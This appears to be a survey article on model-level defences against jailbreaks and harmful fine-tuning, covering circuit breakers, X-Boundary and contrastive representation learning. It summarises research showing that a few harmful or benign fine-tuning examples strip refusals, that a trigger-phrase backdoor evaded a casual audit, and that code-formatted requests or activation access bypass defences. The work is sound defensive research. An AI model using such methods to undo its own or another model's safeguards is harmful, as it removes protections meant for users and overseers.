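# Model-level defences against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning

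## How safety training is undone, and how a defence is judged

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next word and picking one of the likely ones. Developers first train the model to predict enormous quantities of text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for working malware. Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning can both undo this training to refuse. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. *Harmful fine-tuning* is further training that weakens the model's safety behaviour, intentionally or not. A provider can respond by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Model-level defences instead change the model itself, its training, or how others can later fine-tune it.

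### Weights, gradients and refusals

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned, usually billions of them, arranged in tables called matrices. They stay the same from one request to the next. Its *activations*, or representations, are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every word, multiplies it by the layer's weights and passes on a new list, so the activations are specific to the text being processed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses *tampering* to mean changes to weights or activations that weaken a model's safeguards.

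Training adjusts the weights by means of a *loss*, a single number for how badly the model did on an example. In fine-tuning this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired answer. If the model gave the right next word a probability of 90%, the loss on that word is about 0.1; if it gave it 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Each training step moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

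new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write a customer's fine-tuning job as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the customer wants. The sum runs over all the examples in the customer's file. No term in the formula refers to safety. Training makes the answers in the file more probable, and the model keeps its earlier behaviour only to the extent that the weight updates happen not to change it.

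*Refusal training* works the same way. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the provider fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Commercial developers generally add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample answers guide the training. Both methods change the weights so that the model is likely to refuse and unlikely to give a harmful answer, and later changes to the weights can reverse this.

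How large a later shift has to be depends partly on the method. *Full-parameter fine-tuning* lets every weight change, while the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) keeps the original matrices fixed and learns a small addition to them. LoRA writes this addition as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16,777,216 weights, these could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, where 8 is the *rank* of the addition. The number of values to learn is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), here 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one 256th of the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable values and a third of the memory use. Ordinary customers can fine-tune large models only because of these savings, which also mean that removing a model's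 refusals takes few resources.

### The 2023 fine-tuning experiments

Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with experiments on two models that are now of historical interest. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download and modify), on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. None of these requests appeared in the harmful training data. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

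| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none with harmful content (highest of several run lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a common instruction-following dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
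| Dolly, another such dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The job with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and on Llama-2 it took five gradient steps. Both developers had put great effort into the safety training that this fine-tuning undid. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same work, argues that such fine-tuning broadly removes the guardrails over bad behaviour already in the model, rather than adding new bad behaviour. It points out that the models then helped with tasks they had not been trained on, including malware. The obedience examples are perhaps better evidence for that reading, since they gave the model nothing harmful to copy. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model, and later work traced part of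 the weakness to refusals depending on the first few words of an answer.

The last two rows of the table matter more to an honest customer. *Benign fine-tuning*, meaning further training on data with no harmful content, damaged safety in every case, though less than training on harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Careless settings increased the damage, as larger learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the harmfulness rate.

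The effect persists in newer models. In tests of 21 open models, Hossain and colleagues found in 2026 that benign fine-tuning still raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. Research has since turned to which harmless examples cause the problem. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, and studies when this also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. A customer annoyed by needless refusals might well assemble such a dataset in good faith.

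Qi and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was to mix refusals into the training data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its original 1.8%. With Alpaca, 1,000 refusals lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The second remedy was to screen the data before training. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests. GPT-4, a stricter screener, flagged all 100 harmful examples but none of the ten obedience examples. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that screening training examples one at a time is inherently limited, because an attacker can teach harmful behaviour through data that looks harmless.

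### Four threat models and three stages of defence

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change and what the defender still controls. A language model's defender can act at up to three stages. An *alignment-stage defence* is applied before the provider releases the model or offers it for fine-tuning. A *fine-tuning-stage defence* acts while the model trains on the user's data, so the defender must control that training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides fine-tuning-stage methods into those that keep the model close to its original, safe state and those that look for harmful examples and stop the model from learning them. A *post-fine-tuning defence* repairs the weights after training.

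| Who might weaken the safeguards | What that person controls | What the provider controls | Possible stages of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who only writes prompts | The input text | The weights and all training | Alignment |
| A customer with harmless data | The training examples; with open weights, the whole training run | On a service, the training run and its result | All three, though with open weights the customer must apply the last two |
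| A customer of a fine-tuning service who mixes in harmful data | The training examples, sometimes a setting or two | The original model, the training run and its result | All three |
| A holder of open weights who wants the safeguards gone | Everything after release | The model up to its release | Alignment |

Jailbreaks belong to the first row. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a jailbreak interferes with a model only while it is in use, whereas fine-tuning lets an attacker change the weights. When an attacker can only write prompts, the provider has no customer training to supervise and nothing to repair afterwards, so a model-level defence has to be part of the model's own training.

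Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data may be willing to help keep it safe. Henderson and colleagues imagine someone who customises a model for a school app without realising that the tuning has also removed its safety measures. Such a person would gladly use a safer training method if one were available, even on an open-weight model, where the original developer cannot control the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could mix in safety data by default. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of safety tests after every update, and adds that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a model has stayed safe after local fine-tuning.

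Most research on harmful fine-tuning assumes the third situation, a *fine-tuning service*, in which users upload data and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model. Liu and colleagues suppose that a proportion *p* of the uploaded examples is harmful and that the provider cannot separate these from the rest. They also suppose that the provider has two datasets, one pairing harmful requests with safe answers and the other pairing them with harmful answers. In one of their comparisons, with 1,000 training examples and no defence, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 15.1% of test requests when the data was clean and to 27.6% when a tenth of it was harmful. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* assumes that the provider can act only before fine-tuning, never sees the customer's data and does not know *p*. A defence that works under those stricter conditions is more useful because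 it does not depend on guessing the attack.

On a fine-tuning service, repairing the model after training gives the provider more control over the safety of what it releases. Other defences may work only for certain learning rates or numbers of training steps, as *Antibody* (2026) notes.

The market for fine-tuning services has changed since 2023. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies are moving the opposite way. The start-up Thinking Machines focuses on customisation. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it offers its Inkling model for fine-tuning on its own platform and has published the full weights.

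The fourth situation, in which the developer publishes the weights, is the hardest for a defender. The attacker can run any kind of training, choose every setting, alter the activations directly, and start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails. Hossain and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce a defence during or after fine-tuning once copies circulate without oversight, which leaves only what the developer built in beforehand. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

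A developer can also plan for the safeguards to fail. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models. The fine-tuned model fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already had. A test like this measures what an attacker would gain by tampering but does not prevent the tampering.

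### Measures of harm and usefulness

The simplest measure of a defence is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model complies with. Papers use several names for it, and the result depends heavily on how answers are judged, so the same percentage can mean different things in two papers. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only answers that GPT-4 gave the top grade, while Liu and colleagues' harmful score counts any answer that an automatic classifier marks as unsafe.

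A high success rate can also include answers that are of little use to an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing ways of scoring jailbreaks greatly overstated their success compared with human judgement. One reason, which they had not expected, was that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help but does so badly. Their alternative uses requests that call for specific harmful information. The *StrongREJECT score* runs from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing the answer is, and it matched human judgements better than earlier automatic measures did.

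The StrongREJECT score still has weaknesses. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were half useful, and these are different risks. More seriously, a convincing answer can score well even if it is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B solely to maximise its StrongREJECT score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. It still scored as harmful, but it had lost much of the ability that would make its help dangerous. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general abilities, and in their main comparisons they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro.

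*Utility*, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, needs measuring twice for this reason. Measuring it after the defence is applied but before any attack shows how much the defence degrades the model for honest users. Measuring it again after the attack shows how much performance the attacker has kept. Researchers use general benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro or MT-Bench, which grades conversation, or accuracy on the customer's own task. A good utility score alone is not evidence of safety, and on a fine-tuning service it can mislead. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* assumes an attacker who wants the customer's task to go well, because intact accuracy hides the damage. Benchmarks also don't always fall together. When MMLU-Pro fell by a tenth or more in Hossain and colleagues' experiments, tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and instruction-following fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases,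 so a single test would still miss some losses.

Utility benchmarks can overlook *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A model might do very well on exam questions and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Unless over-refusal is also measured, the easiest way to reduce the attack success rate to zero is to refuse every request. Over-refusal can't be the only measure either, because a model with no safeguards would score perfectly on it.

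Even a full set of measures covers only the inputs that evaluators thought to try. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. On their standard test, its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger, close enough to the original model's 1.8% to pass a casual audit, but 63.3% with it.

Comparing defences across papers is harder still. The 2024 survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* draws no conclusion about which kind of defence works best against which kind of attack, because no defence in it had been tested against all of the attacks. Results also depend on the choice of safety test. Hossain and colleagues ran both StrongREJECT and the 2023 policy test of Qi and colleagues on tampered models, and the increases in the two scores had a correlation of only 0.54.

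## Circuit breakers: rerouting the activations behind harmful answers

Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful answers, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still elicit them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence for when refusal fails. They train the model to redirect activations that would lead to harmful text into ones from which it cannot usefully continue. A model with these *circuit breakers* may begin a harmful answer, but it then usually lapses into nonsense. They recommend a particular training method called *representation rerouting*.

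Circuit breaking is an alignment-stage defence. Zou and colleagues designed it to stop people from using prompts or direct manipulation of activations to get content a model should never produce. The training does not prepare the model for later fine-tuning, so its scores after tampering have to be considered separately.

Zou and colleagues prefer circuit breakers to training on known jailbreaks because a model trained against one kind of jailbreak often fails against the next, whereas every successful attack has to end in a harmful answer. They assume that the activations behind that answer are much the same whatever prompt produced it. If so, a defender needs to cover only a limited set of harmful outputs, however the attacker reached them. They also point out that a model writes its answer one word at a time, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, while the defence can interrupt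 at any point. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about activations, which experiments can test.

### The training procedure

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives LoRA adapters, the small additions to its weight matrices described earlier. At each step both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their activations. The frozen copy serves as a reference only during training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed.

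The text comes from two datasets. One, the *circuit breaker set*, contains harmful material. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, and they discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their later tests. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request may produce the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer, so for these models they added examples that contain the harmful answer without the request. On Llama-3-8B, this addition lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

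The *retain set* contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and harmless questions from XSTest that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama-3 it also includes harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing them and the circuit breaker serves as a second line of defence. When Zou and colleagues left these refusals out, average attack success fell further, to 0.6%, but the model became worse at conversation.

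For harmful text, training minimises the *rerouting loss*:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the activation in the frozen copy, and h′ is the activation at the same layer and position in the text in the copy being trained. The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

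Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers and the frozen copy gave (3, 4). Before training, the other copy also gives (3, 4), and the loss is 1. If training moves the new activation to (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, so the loss has barely fallen, to 0.96. If the new activation reaches (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles, the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, and the loss is 0.

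Turning the vector further, to (−3, −4), would give a cosine of −1, but ReLU makes that a loss of 0 too, so reversing the original direction doesn't reduce the loss any further. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so many directions are at right angles to the original one, and the loss does not specify which the model should use. This probably explains why the output so often turns into gibberish, since the training removes the old meaning without supplying a new one.

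For text in the retain set, the *retain loss* is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two activations:

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖₂

In the same example, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a retain loss of √2, or about 1.41, and moving to (4, −3) would give √50, or about 7.07. The loss is zero only if the activation doesn't change. Unlike the rerouting loss, the retain loss measures changes in length as well as direction. Without it, training could lower the rerouting loss by turning all activations, including harmless ones.

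The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. At step t out of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps, so the weights begin at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. Starting the retain loss at zero does little harm because the two copies of the model are identical at that point. The retain loss's weight then grows as rerouting begins to disturb how the model processes harmless text.

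Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Training took only 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random direction, as an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge does. This training failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, it reduced attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the model scored 7.1 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.5 for rerouting.

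To test whether the mechanism worked as intended, the researchers gave both the original and the protected Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer. The two models' activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the protected model had added a word of its own. With Mistral, when the researchers disguised a key word in the opening, the activations diverged only after the model had started writing. They report that this later interruption is common under attack, with the model starting to write harmful text that becomes meaningless before it reveals anything useful.

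### The 2024 results

The main experiments used two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks and automated attacks. Zou and colleagues tested each model with plain requests and with nine kinds of attack, labelled the answers with a classifier, and checked the labels by hand. The training data contained none of the attacks, but they were not strictly unseen, because the researchers chose settings using attack examples from HarmBench's validation set.

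| Test | Mistral-7B, before and after | Llama-3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% → 6.8% | 8.3% → 0.0% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Text found by gradient search | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Start of the answer supplied by the attacker | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
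| Manipulated input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Manipulated activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

Input embeddings are the numbers a model first converts words into. Usually, only someone who runs the model can change them. The averages combine attacks by such people with attacks by ordinary users. For Llama-3, most of the drop in the overall average comes from attacks that need more access than a prompt. On the seven tests in which the attacker supplies only a prompt, its average attack success rate still fell substantially, from 17.8% to 2.4%. On Mistral, prompts refined by another language model remained the hardest to block and still worked almost a quarter of the time.

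Circuit breakers lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. These drops are all under 1%, but scores on one of the six tests, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, fell by about two points for both models.

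Gradient-search attacks succeeded slightly less often against a version of Mistral trained to resist them (7.8%) than against the version with circuit breakers (11.2%). But the adversarially trained model did much worse across all ten tests, with an average attack success rate of 31.7%, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. Part of the gap in MT-Bench scores may be because it started from a less polished version of Mistral.

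Zou and colleagues also built *Cygnet*, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and only attacks that manipulated the embeddings succeeded. It scored 8.21 on MT-Bench, higher than the original Llama-3. Zou and colleagues describe the drop in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but a fall from 38.1% to 0.8% is closer to a factor of 48. Because Cygnet combines several methods, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to circuit breakers.

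### Images, agents and kinds of harm

The same training worked on a model that answers questions about pictures. Zou and colleagues took 133 harmful pairs of image and text and altered the images by gradient search to make the model comply. The original model complied with 91.0% of these requests, and the protected one with 14.3%. The training barely changed scores on two benchmarks of ordinary visual tasks. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0% with unaltered images, but compliance rose to 96.2% under attack.

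The test for agents, which are models that act by calling software functions, used 100 purpose-written requests whose harm lay in the action, such as sending a fraudulent email. Circuit breakers reduced Llama-3's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the model was forced to begin its reply with a function call, they reduced compliance from 82% to 14%, while a safety instruction reduced it only to 78%. The model's score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly with circuit breakers, from 74.8 to 76.0.

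Each of these two experiments needed its own circuit breaker set, one of harmful images and the other of harmful function calls. Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests why. They divided their text data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on. Its protection against the others depended on how similar they were to its training data, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The defence needs examples of the harm, though it may not need examples of attacks.

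### Reading the activations instead of changing them

If harmful answers have recognisable activations, a provider could monitor for them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this with *harmfulness probes*, small classifiers that predict whether an activation belongs to harmful text. They trained the probes on the same circuit breaker and retain sets. A probe checked every word of the answer, and if it flagged one, the system stopped and showed a refusal. They tuned the probe's threshold so that probing and rerouting led to refusals for about the same share of harmless requests.

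| Average attack success over five tests | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Representation rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better on average, but the better probe beat it on Mistral against both human-written jailbreaks and manipulated embeddings. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since the attacker did not know about them or try to fool them. Even so, a classifier with two small layers provided most of the benefit without changing the model. It also ends with a clear refusal, while a triggered circuit breaker may leave the user with gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker has acted, stop the answer and explain why.

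### The cost for harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues tested 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and counted incoherent answers as refusals. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6% of the requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

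Independent tests were less favourable. A few days after the company Gray Swan released the code and models, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that refusals of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look suspicious. This is compatible with the WildChat result, because most WildChat requests are nowhere near a sensitive subject. That result therefore reflects the average user's experience better than that of a nurse or a security engineer.

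In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the same over-refusal problem on four benchmarks and traced it to the model's activations. They trained their own circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data, and compared them with a modified method, also called X-Boundary.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
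| Over-refusal, XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| Over-refusal, OKTest | 9.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Over-refusal, PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| Attack success, ActorAttack | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Attack success, RedQueen | 25.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, Crescendo | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The last three rows are attacks that unfold over a conversation. Mathematics and coding scores barely changed under circuit breakers.

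Lu and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to harmless questions whose activations are very close to those of harmful ones. For example, a question about what methamphetamine does to the body shares much of its vocabulary with a request to make it. Neither of the two losses trains the model to keep such cases apart, so both are rerouted. X-Boundary adds a *separation loss*, which pushes the activations of refusals to harmful requests away from those of borderline but harmless text, and it puts more borderline text in the retain set. It lowered over-refusal by about 20 points on average with almost no loss of protection. This suggests that much of the over-refusal came from how the model separated harmful from harmless text and was not needed for protection, although refusals on PHTest were still twice as common as in the original model.

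Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that some such loss is unavoidable. Their theorem states that, outside simple linear cases, any transformation that makes activations statistically independent of harmfulness distorts them more than replacing them all with one constant would, which would destroy all useful information. This is too strong as stated. Suppose one number in an activation encoded harmfulness and an unrelated number encoded the language of the text. Overwriting the first number with its average would erase the harmfulness and leave the language readable. It is still plausible that, where harmful and harmless meanings share the same numbers, changing one disturbs the other. Circuit breakers also do less than erase harmfulness, because they leave harmful text easy to recognise from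 its activations.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later reported a more favourable result in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, with over-refusal of 16.5% for circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, against 39.5% for ordinary refusal training on their own data. However, half of their 200 test prompts came from XSTest, which Zou and colleagues also used for their retain set. Xie and colleagues still consider the gibberish a serious drawback in any application where people need a clear and timely refusal.

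### Longer conversations and unfamiliar attacks

Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and later results support their caution. *D-Judge* (2026) tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B against five multi-turn attacks, which succeeded between 12.9% and 23.4% of the time, with an average of 17.0%. The average is well above the 3.8% in the original experiments, although the attacks differ. Lu and colleagues' figures show that training on longer conversations helps, but ActorAttack still succeeded about one time in six.

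Single-turn prompts can also get past circuit breakers. Xie and colleagues retested the defence on four model families in 2025. On Llama-3-8B, gradient search never succeeded and supplying the start of the answer worked 0.6% of the time, which supports the original findings. But when the harmful request was written as a programming task, the attack succeeded 45.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% without the defence. On Llama-2-7B, the defence reduced the same attack's success rate only from 49.0% to 42.1%. The attack worked much less often on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, at 15.4% and 9.8% with the defence.

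This is probably the most damaging evidence against the idea that harmful answers have the same activations however an attacker obtains them. An answer written as code may have different activations from the short prose answers in the circuit breaker set. This would fit the experiment with categories of harm, where protection weakened as the test moved away from the training data. Broader data might fix the programming case, but the defender would again have to anticipate what attackers will try, though only in the kinds of output they request. Xie and colleagues' own defence, which trains a model to refuse even without the activations associated with refusal, did much better on Llama-3 (0.2%) but much worse on Mistral (73.5%), so neither method generalises reliably from one model to another.

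Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested the two published models with access to their internals, and attack success rose from 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both. They add that such access is an unrealistically strong threat for a closed model and matters mainly for open-weight ones. Three other open models failed in the same way, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers, but the retest undermines the original claim that they are exceptionally robust when attackers have such access.

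### Contrastive representation learning

X-Boundary uses one extra loss to separate harmful from borderline text. *Contrastive representation learning* (CRL), long used in face recognition, is a more general approach that trains a model to place the activations of similar examples close together and those of dissimilar examples far apart. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the circuit-breaker loss is a simplified special case of a contrastive loss.

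Seen this way, circuit breakers keep harmless activations near their old positions and move harmful ones away from theirs. They do not require the new harmful activations to be far from the harmless ones, or close to each other. CRL adds both requirements through a *triplet loss*, which compares an activation with one example it should be near and one it should be far from:

triplet loss = ReLU(distance to the near example − distance to the far example + margin)

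For harmful text, the near example is the average of the new harmful activations in the current batch, and the far example is the old activation of the same text. Suppose the new activation is at distance 2 from the near example and 3 from the far one, and the margin is 2. The loss is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and it reaches zero once the far example is at least 4 away, if the near distance stays at 2. Gathering harmful activations in one place should make the model respond to them more uniformly, for instance with a standard warning. For harmless text, the near example is the old activation and the far example is the harmful average. A third term keeps the new model's word probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's.

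Simko and colleagues also changed how they obtained harmful activations. A model with refusal training easily refuses plain harmful requests, so its activations on them are a poor guide to what happens in a successful attack. The researchers inserted a small module at a random layer, trained it to elicit harmful answers, and used the resulting activations as harder examples. The technique is related to latent adversarial training, which trains a model against perturbed activations.

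The table shows results on Llama-3-8B. RepBend, another successor to circuit breakers, measures straight-line distance instead of direction. The figures for the embedding attack use the most harmful result from six configurations per request.

| Defence | Gradient-search attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
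| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| CRL | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| CRL with harder examples | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

CRL beat circuit breakers in every column, but the choice of judge makes as much difference as the choice of defence. Under the embedding attack, the success rate against circuit breakers was 90.2% with the HarmBench judge and 29.3% with the StrongREJECT judge. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge tends to rate an answer by its opening words, so it can count the answer as harmful even if the rest is incoherent. This matters a great deal for circuit breakers, which usually let an answer begin and then make it incoherent. Schwinn and Geisler also relied on the HarmBench judge, though they checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and found few errors.

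The samples are also small. The embedding tests used 41 requests, so 12.2% is five requests and 4.9% is two. The harder examples made the results in the other two columns slightly worse, so it is uncertain whether those examples help.

Simko and colleagues also tested how well each defence carries over to unfamiliar wording. They scrambled the capital letters in 159 harmful examples and translated them into five languages. They then divided how far each defence shifted the activations of the altered text by how far it shifted those of the original, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal shifts. On the worst alteration of each example, circuit breakers averaged 0.63 and CRL 0.80. The test measured activations rather than answers, but the result is consistent with the uneven protection that Xie and colleagues saw.

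CRL preserved ordinary abilities about as well as circuit breakers did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 75.4, circuit breakers 75.4 and CRL 74.3, while RepBend fell to 49.1. None of the benchmarks in that comparison measures over-refusal, the weak point of circuit breakers. CRL also takes longer to train, up to 12 hours on one processor for an 8-billion-weight model. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a problem for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Their Mistral model remained more vulnerable than their Llama model, and they warn that a harmless request mistaken for a harmful one could still produce incoherent text.

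### Circuit breakers in use

The clearest commercial use of circuit breakers came from Gray Swan, where Zou and several colleagues had worked on the method. In 2024 the company offered Cygnet to customers over the internet and, under an enterprise agreement, on their own machines. By 2025 it was also selling Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests to other companies' models and that customers can add without retraining anything.

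Evidence from larger developers is thinner. In a draft risk framework of February 2025, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it might use. Six months later, xAI (2025) published a revised framework that listed safety training, system prompts and filters but did not mention circuit breakers. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 lists the same three safeguards. These documents do not show whether Grok ever had circuit breakers, or whether xAI tested and rejected them.

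Recent research mostly treats circuit breakers as one layer among several. Some researchers have added them to models whose training data they had already filtered for dangerous knowledge. *D-Judge* combined them with a system that rewrites a model's outputs to mislead the automated judge that many multi-turn attacks depend on. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the rewriting alone, 17.0% against circuit breakers alone and 3.0% against both together. The experiment used Llama-3-8B, which was more than two years old by then, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would protect the far more capable models now in use.

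## Latent adversarial training: practising against disturbed activations

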